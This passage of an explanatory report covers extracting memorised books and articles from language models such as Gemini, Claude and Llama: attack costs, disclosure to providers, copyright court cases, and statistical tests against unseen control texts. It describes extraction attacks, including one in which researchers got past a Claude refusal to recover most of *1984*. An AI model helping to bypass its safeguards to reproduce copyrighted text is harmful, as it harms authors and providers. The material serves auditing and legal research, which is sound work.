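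For Gemini, the team tried nine combinations of settings on each book, and the amount recovered varied considerably between them. To make the books comparable, they reported every book's results from the combination that worked best on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Other combinations worked better on some books, including *The Great Gatsby*.

Searching for the right settings also adds to the cost. One successful Gemini run on *Harry Potter* cost $2.44, but all the Gemini runs on that book cost $171.26 together. An attacker who already knew the settings would pay the lower price, while one starting from nothing might pay something closer to the higher one.

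### Disclosure and newer models

The team told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, as Nasr and colleagues had done with ChatGPT. When the 90 days ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the models.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on a model released in 2026. Liu and colleagues published their fine-tuning study in March 2026, but it used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which date from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to how much memorised text GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would reproduce. These newer models might reproduce more, because larger models tend to memorise more, or less, because providers have had time to improve their filters.

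Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash do not let users set the temperature to 0, so anyone repeating the experiment on them would have to accept the provider's random sampling. This would probably matter little for a book the model has memorised almost completely, because nearly all the probability falls on the right word. For a less thoroughly memorised book, a wrong word sampled by chance could make the output diverge from the original, and different runs would recover different amounts.

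### The court cases

Copyright lawyers ask whether a model's output infringes an author's rights and whether the model itself is a copy of the books it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, think courts applying current law will most likely decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including Anthropic and Meta, and Cooper worked for Microsoft, a defendant in another, until December 2025.

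If courts did take that view, the Stanford results suggest that the answer would differ between books in the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for $2.44 in response to plain requests, which sounds straightforward, but it produced no long passage from *The Da Vinci Code*. Claude is a harder case because it produced nearly all of *1984* only after the researchers had overcome a refusal, and at a cost of about $113, far more than the price of the book. Much would depend on whether a judge counted a provider's safeguards as part of the difficulty.

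#### GEMA v. OpenAI

A court in Munich has treated a language model as containing copies of song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that the chatbot reproduced them largely word for word in answer to simple questions. On 11 November 2025 the court largely agreed and upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court dismissed a further claim about lyrics that the chatbot had altered and wrongly attributed.

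The same month, an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, holding that the model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures. Lemley and Cooper say that no US court has yet faced the question.

The Munich ruling covers only the nine lyrics and is not final, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, thinks the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

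#### Bartz v. Anthropic

In the best-known US case about Claude, a federal court in California held in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Anthropic settled the remaining dispute, over the pirated books it had downloaded and stored, for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026), and several people have since appealed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). The case did not depend on what Claude can recite, and the settlement leaves open whether a model infringes copyright by writing out *1984*.

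#### Kadrey v. Meta

Extraction evidence helped Meta in the authors' case against it. Even with adversarial prompts, tests could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books, according to McDermott Will & Emery. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* notes that Meta had trained its models further to prevent them from memorising and outputting text. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on fair use, but stressed that the result depended on the evidence these authors had presented.

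That finding is consistent with Llama 3.1 70B's ability to reproduce the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Memorisation varies so much between books that a model could easily have memorised other books in full but none by the thirteen plaintiffs. Cooper also warns against treating extraction as proof of lost sales, because whether a copy can replace the original in the market is a separate legal question that depends on how complete the copy is and how much it costs to obtain.

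The case continues over Meta's use of file-sharing networks to obtain the books. A hearing on that claim is set for 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). In July 2026 the judge made the authors wait to appeal the fair-use ruling until it could go to the appeals court together with other cases, as Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports.

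#### The New York Times and OpenAI

The newest figures come from the lawsuit that the *New York Times* and other news organisations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates for individual publications, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

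The publishers' experts also sent more than 250 million prompts to models and configurations that ordinary ChatGPT users can't use. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and other works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each one. News articles may be harder to extract than famous novels, which appear in many more places on the web. On 4 September 2026 both sides asked the judge to decide the case without a trial.

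The rate of one in 830,000 comes from people who were mostly not trying to copy anything, so it can't be used to estimate what a determined user could extract. The Stanford team got three quarters of a novel from Gemini with 171 deliberate requests, but that result doesn't show how often a novel's text appears in ordinary conversations. A court will care more about the logs if it wants to know how much ordinary use harms publishers, and more about the extraction if it is asking whether the model contains a copy.

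## When a match shows memorisation

A court that accepts extracted text as evidence needs to know whether the model would have written the same words without training on them. Most of the studies above relied on a rule of thumb that a match must be at least 50 tokens long. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replace this rule with a measurement, running the same extraction procedure on text the model can't have seen.

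A deliberately silly test shows why extraction experiments also need passages the model wasn't trained on. The instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B was told to repeat the openings of 6,000 Wikipedia articles word for word, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 newer than that data. It copied 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones. Testing only the training passages would have given a 70% success rate that had nothing to do with memorisation.

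A more serious published test can fail in the same way. It searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence, and treats the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky passed, but so did a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. The prompt for Brunson's sentence contained several of its words. Llama may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing this test is no evidence that it did.

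### Comparing with text the model never saw

A matched comparison needs two sets of passages. The candidates are passages the model trained on, or may have trained on. The controls are passages it can't have trained on but that resemble the candidates as closely as possible in source, format and length. The tester uses the same kind of prompt, the same decoding rule and the same scoring for both sets, and counts a candidate as memorised only if it scores higher than nearly all the controls.

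Anything that makes text easy to produce for reasons other than memorisation will raise the controls' scores too. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 in 2021 had to rule out prompts that ask for repetition, and used zlib to discount repetitive text. A matched comparison needs no special rule for either, because unseen text would score just as highly under the same conditions.

The score can be the extraction probability, or simply one for a match and zero for a miss. To decide how high is high enough, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical method that depends only on how the scores rank. For a candidate $s$ and controls $w_1,\ldots,w_N$, the p-value is

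$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\text{score}(w_i)\ge\text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

Suppose a tester has 19 controls, and their two highest extraction probabilities are 0.02 and 0.004. A candidate with a probability of 0.05 beats all 19, so its p-value is 1/20, or 5%. A candidate with a probability of 0.01 has one control above it, so its p-value is 2/20, or 10%. If the tester accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, only the first candidate counts as memorised.

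If the candidate were just another unseen passage like the 19 controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come top by chance one time in 20. This is true whatever the scores look like. Counting ties against the candidate can only make the test stricter. With 19 controls, the p-value can never fall below 5%, and a tester who wants at most one false alarm in 1,000 needs at least 999 controls.

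The false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, a candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control. For 95% of possible sets, the true rate at that threshold is between 0.03% and 0.21%. The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so a tester who checked 5,000 unseen passages would expect about five false alarms.

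### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

OLMo 2 suits this test because its training data is public. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. They gave the 32B base model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding returned the next 10 or 50 tokens.

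| Suffix length | Training passages returned | Rate for unseen passages | Share that predictability could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

At 10 tokens, the model returned 91 of the unseen control passages, a rate of 92/5,001 after adding one to both counts, as the p-value formula does. It returned 377 training passages, and predictability alone could account for about a quarter of them. The model did train on all 377, but the comparison can't show which ones it had memorised. An experiment without controls would have counted them all as extraction. The 10-token tests by Chen and Shokri, described earlier, had no controls of this kind.

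The model returned only one control at 50 tokens, and it contained text from before the cutoff. This is good support for the 50-token rule, at least for encyclopedia articles.

A longer suffix lowers the raw rate but gives stronger evidence. The researchers also scored each passage by its extraction probability under top-k sampling, using thresholds that gave a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. With a 10-token suffix, a passage needed a probability above 0.95, because the model assigned probabilities near 1 to some endings that were not in its training data. With 50 tokens, a probability above 0.0000089 was enough. After subtracting the false alarm rate, 1.06% of the training passages counted as memorised at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50.

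#### Faulty controls

Text published after a model's cutoff can still contain older text. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 controls, and most of the 12 scored very highly, which raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, where a candidate must score higher than every control, removing the 12 increased the share counted as memorised from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contaminated controls therefore lead to missed memorisation rather than false claims of it.

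Poor matching is more dangerous, because the threshold will be too low if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for some reason other than memorisation. Wikipedia articles from 2024 might have this problem, since some describe people and events absent from the model's training data. In that case predictability would explain more than a quarter of the 10-token matches.

Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so anyone testing whether a model memorised the existing ones has to use other mysteries as controls and say so.

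### Memorised text that nobody could extract

To test a single book, Cooper and colleagues compared it with a newer book by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B had trained on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) but not on *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). The researchers moved a window through both books and calculated the extraction probability of each 50-token suffix, using the true preceding 50 tokens as the prompt and top-k sampling with k = 40. They removed quotations from older works, then set the threshold at $10^{-21}$, just above the highest-scoring passage in the newer book.

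That threshold is very low, but over 50 tokens it corresponds to an average probability of about 38% per token, which no passage of the newer novel exceeded. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, points out that a generative model gives every possible text some probability, so a court should ask whether the probability is too high for coincidence. A good model writes fluent English, so it will come much closer to any novel by chance than random typing would, and the test for coincidence has to allow for that.

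The next table shows how much of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the threshold and how much an attacker would have a 95% chance of extracting with up to 100,000 queries per passage. Near-verbatim means within five edits.

| Share of the book | Verbatim | Near-verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of memorisation | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| Recoverable within 100,000 queries | 12.3% | 18.7% |

The near-verbatim figure in the top row is the lower one because the researchers calculated it by beam search, which misses much of the less probable text and so gives only a minimum. The 68.5% includes the 12.3%, so Llama had memorised about 56% of the book too weakly for 100,000 queries to return it. A passage needs an average probability of about 81% per token to be returned within that many queries, compared with 38% to count as memorised.

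Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorised only if it beats the controls and an attacker could extract it with near certainty within a realistic budget. The distinction matters in court if judges treat a model as a copy only of works that are easy to extract, as Lemley and Cooper expect.

Even 12.3% overstates what a text-only attacker could achieve. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, 100,000 queries cost $240 per passage. A novel of 100,000 tokens has 2,000 separate 50-token suffixes, so querying each one 100,000 times would cost $480,000, and the attacker would need the true text that comes before each suffix.

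An attacker who sees probabilities can extract memorised text with far less compute. Beam search, which used about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim and 17.1% near-verbatim. This included about 2% of the book that 100,000 samples would probably have missed. How much text an attacker can extract therefore depends partly on the access that the provider sells, but that access doesn't change how much the model has memorised.

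The 68.5% figure is less certain than the Wikipedia rates. The threshold comes from the highest score in one control book, so it has no guaranteed false alarm rate, and another unseen thriller might contain a more predictable passage. The measure also counts a stretch of text as memorised if any one of the overlapping suffixes covering it passes. But with a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the book still passed, so the choice of threshold does not explain the gap between memorised and extractable text.

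The results differed greatly between books, as they did in the 2025 experiments on commercial models. Llama had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although all three were in its training data.

### Whether a match proves training

Some researchers doubt that a model's ability to complete a passage proves it was trained on that passage. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They looked for documents whose first 25 tokens were enough for a model to return the next 25 exactly, and found about 152,000 for the model with 1.6 billion weights. They deleted these 50-token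 passages from the data and trained a new model on the rest.

When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. They then deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This stricter filter removed about 31% of the training data, but the new model still completed about 1% of the passages.

Many of the surviving passages came from pages built on a template. One genealogy site uses the same wording for every surname, so deleting the page for one surname leaves that wording on the others. The researchers searched the training data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found some for each. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive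 passage by itself. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact deletion with 1,000 passages and a small OLMo 2 model, and found that much of what the model could complete was licences and other boilerplate.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many corrupted copies of a text newer than the models, such as a news article. No copy contained a long run of the original wording, but many of the models could then complete the original almost perfectly. Even a model with half a billion weights could do this when half the tokens in every copy were random. A developer could therefore truthfully say that an article's sentences appear nowhere in its training data, even though its model can recite the article.

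Cooper and colleagues reply that a passage counts as part of the training data if the data contains any version of it within a set number of edits, so a page that differs only in the surname still counts. On this definition, most of the 40% is ordinary memorised text. They add that evidence from extraction is always specific to one procedure and one set of controls, so the failure of one procedure doesn't discredit the others.

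The reply is convincing for template pages, but it leaves two gaps. First, it objects that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-copies from the text they treated as unseen, although their strictest filter must have removed most of them. The passages that survived that filter do not undermine matched comparisons, because a model would continue an unseen count in Roman numerals as well as a seen one. The second and harder gap is the corrupted copies. A copy with half its tokens changed is far outside the five-edit limit, so by this definition the model never trained on the text it recites. But the researchers made these copies deliberately and found nothing like them in ordinary web pages.

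The two groups, which share an author in Percy Liang of Stanford, agree on nearly all the facts and differ mainly over what "trained on" should mean. Whether the training data had the exact text or a near-copy matters to a novelist who wants to prove that a company used a particular file, but not to a person whose address a model gives out. A single 50-token match could come from a quotation in a review, but a match that runs for whole chapters could not.

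The deletion experiment also implies that removing a text from the training data and retraining from scratch may not stop a model from producing the text if near-copies remain. Such retraining is the most thorough way for a provider to make a model forget a text.

### Testing without probabilities

An auditor with text-only access can't calculate an extraction probability, but the conformal test works with any score. The simplest is the number of times a passage appears in a fixed number of replies. Suppose an auditor sends 100 queries for each of 99 controls and 100 for one candidate. If no control appears and the candidate appears once, the p-value is 1/100. The 10,000 queries would cost about $24 at Fable 5.2 prices, and each further candidate would add 24 cents because the controls can be reused. A p-value of 1/1,000 would take 999 controls and cost about $240.

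The controls must get as many attempts as the candidates, because every extra reply is another chance for a lucky match. They must also get the same kind of prompt. In the 2026 study that fine-tuned models on novels, the prompts were detailed plot summaries of the passages the researchers hoped to extract. As Cooper points out, a capable model could match short phrases by rearranging the words in the summary, but the researchers discounted only runs of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt.

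Their own results suggest that this happened. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented stories instead of real novels, it reproduced 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* by their measure, although no reply copied more than 18 consecutive words. This is not a true control, because GPT-4o may well have trained on the novel. Cooper argues that they should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended.

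Control texts must be newer than the model's training data, and the auditor has to turn off any web search that the service offers, since a model can quote a new article that it has just looked up. An unpublished chapter by the same author would be a closer match than anything in print, if the author were willing to send it to the provider. It is often hard to be certain that a text was not in the training data, as Cooper and colleagues note in their beam search study, but mistakenly using a control that was in the data only makes the test stricter.

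Without controls, the best substitute is to count only long matches of varied text that was not in the prompt. The OLMo result supports a minimum of 50 tokens for ordinary prose. Templates, lists and licences would need a longer minimum, since a model can produce longer matches for these without having been trained on the particular page.

### Why finding nothing proves little

The conformal test limits false alarms but not misses. OLMo 2 32B had trained on all 5,000 Wikipedia candidates, yet greedy decoding returned the 50-token suffix for only 37 of them. Even the test based on extraction probabilities flagged fewer than 3%.

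Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a Wikipedia passage. The table uses the measured rates to show how confident the auditor should be that the model trained on the passage after each possible result.

| Test | After a match | After no match |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, 10 tokens | 80% | 48.5% |
| Greedy decoding, 50 tokens | 95% | 49.8% |
| Extraction probability above the threshold, 50 tokens | 96% | 49.3% |

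A 50-token match is almost conclusive evidence that the model memorised the text, but a failure to match is very little evidence that it didn't. A failure on a commercial chatbot is even weaker evidence, because chat training or an output filter can suppress memorised text. The 2025 experiment recovered almost nothing of *The Da Vinci Code* from the commercial models. Those models may have memorised little of the book, or they may resemble Llama, which had memorised most of it but returned only a small part.

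Testing more passages helps if they come from many different documents. At OLMo's rate of 0.74%, an auditor who tested 400 unrelated training passages would have about a 95% chance of at least one match, so finding none would be real evidence that the model had not trained on them. Finding no match among passages from a single book is much weaker evidence, because a model may train on a book and memorise none of it. Only one 50-token suffix in all of *Killer Instinct* exceeded the threshold, and even that one was probably far too unlikely for sampling to produce. An auditor who tested every page of that novel and got no match would be wrong to conclude that Meta had not trained on it.
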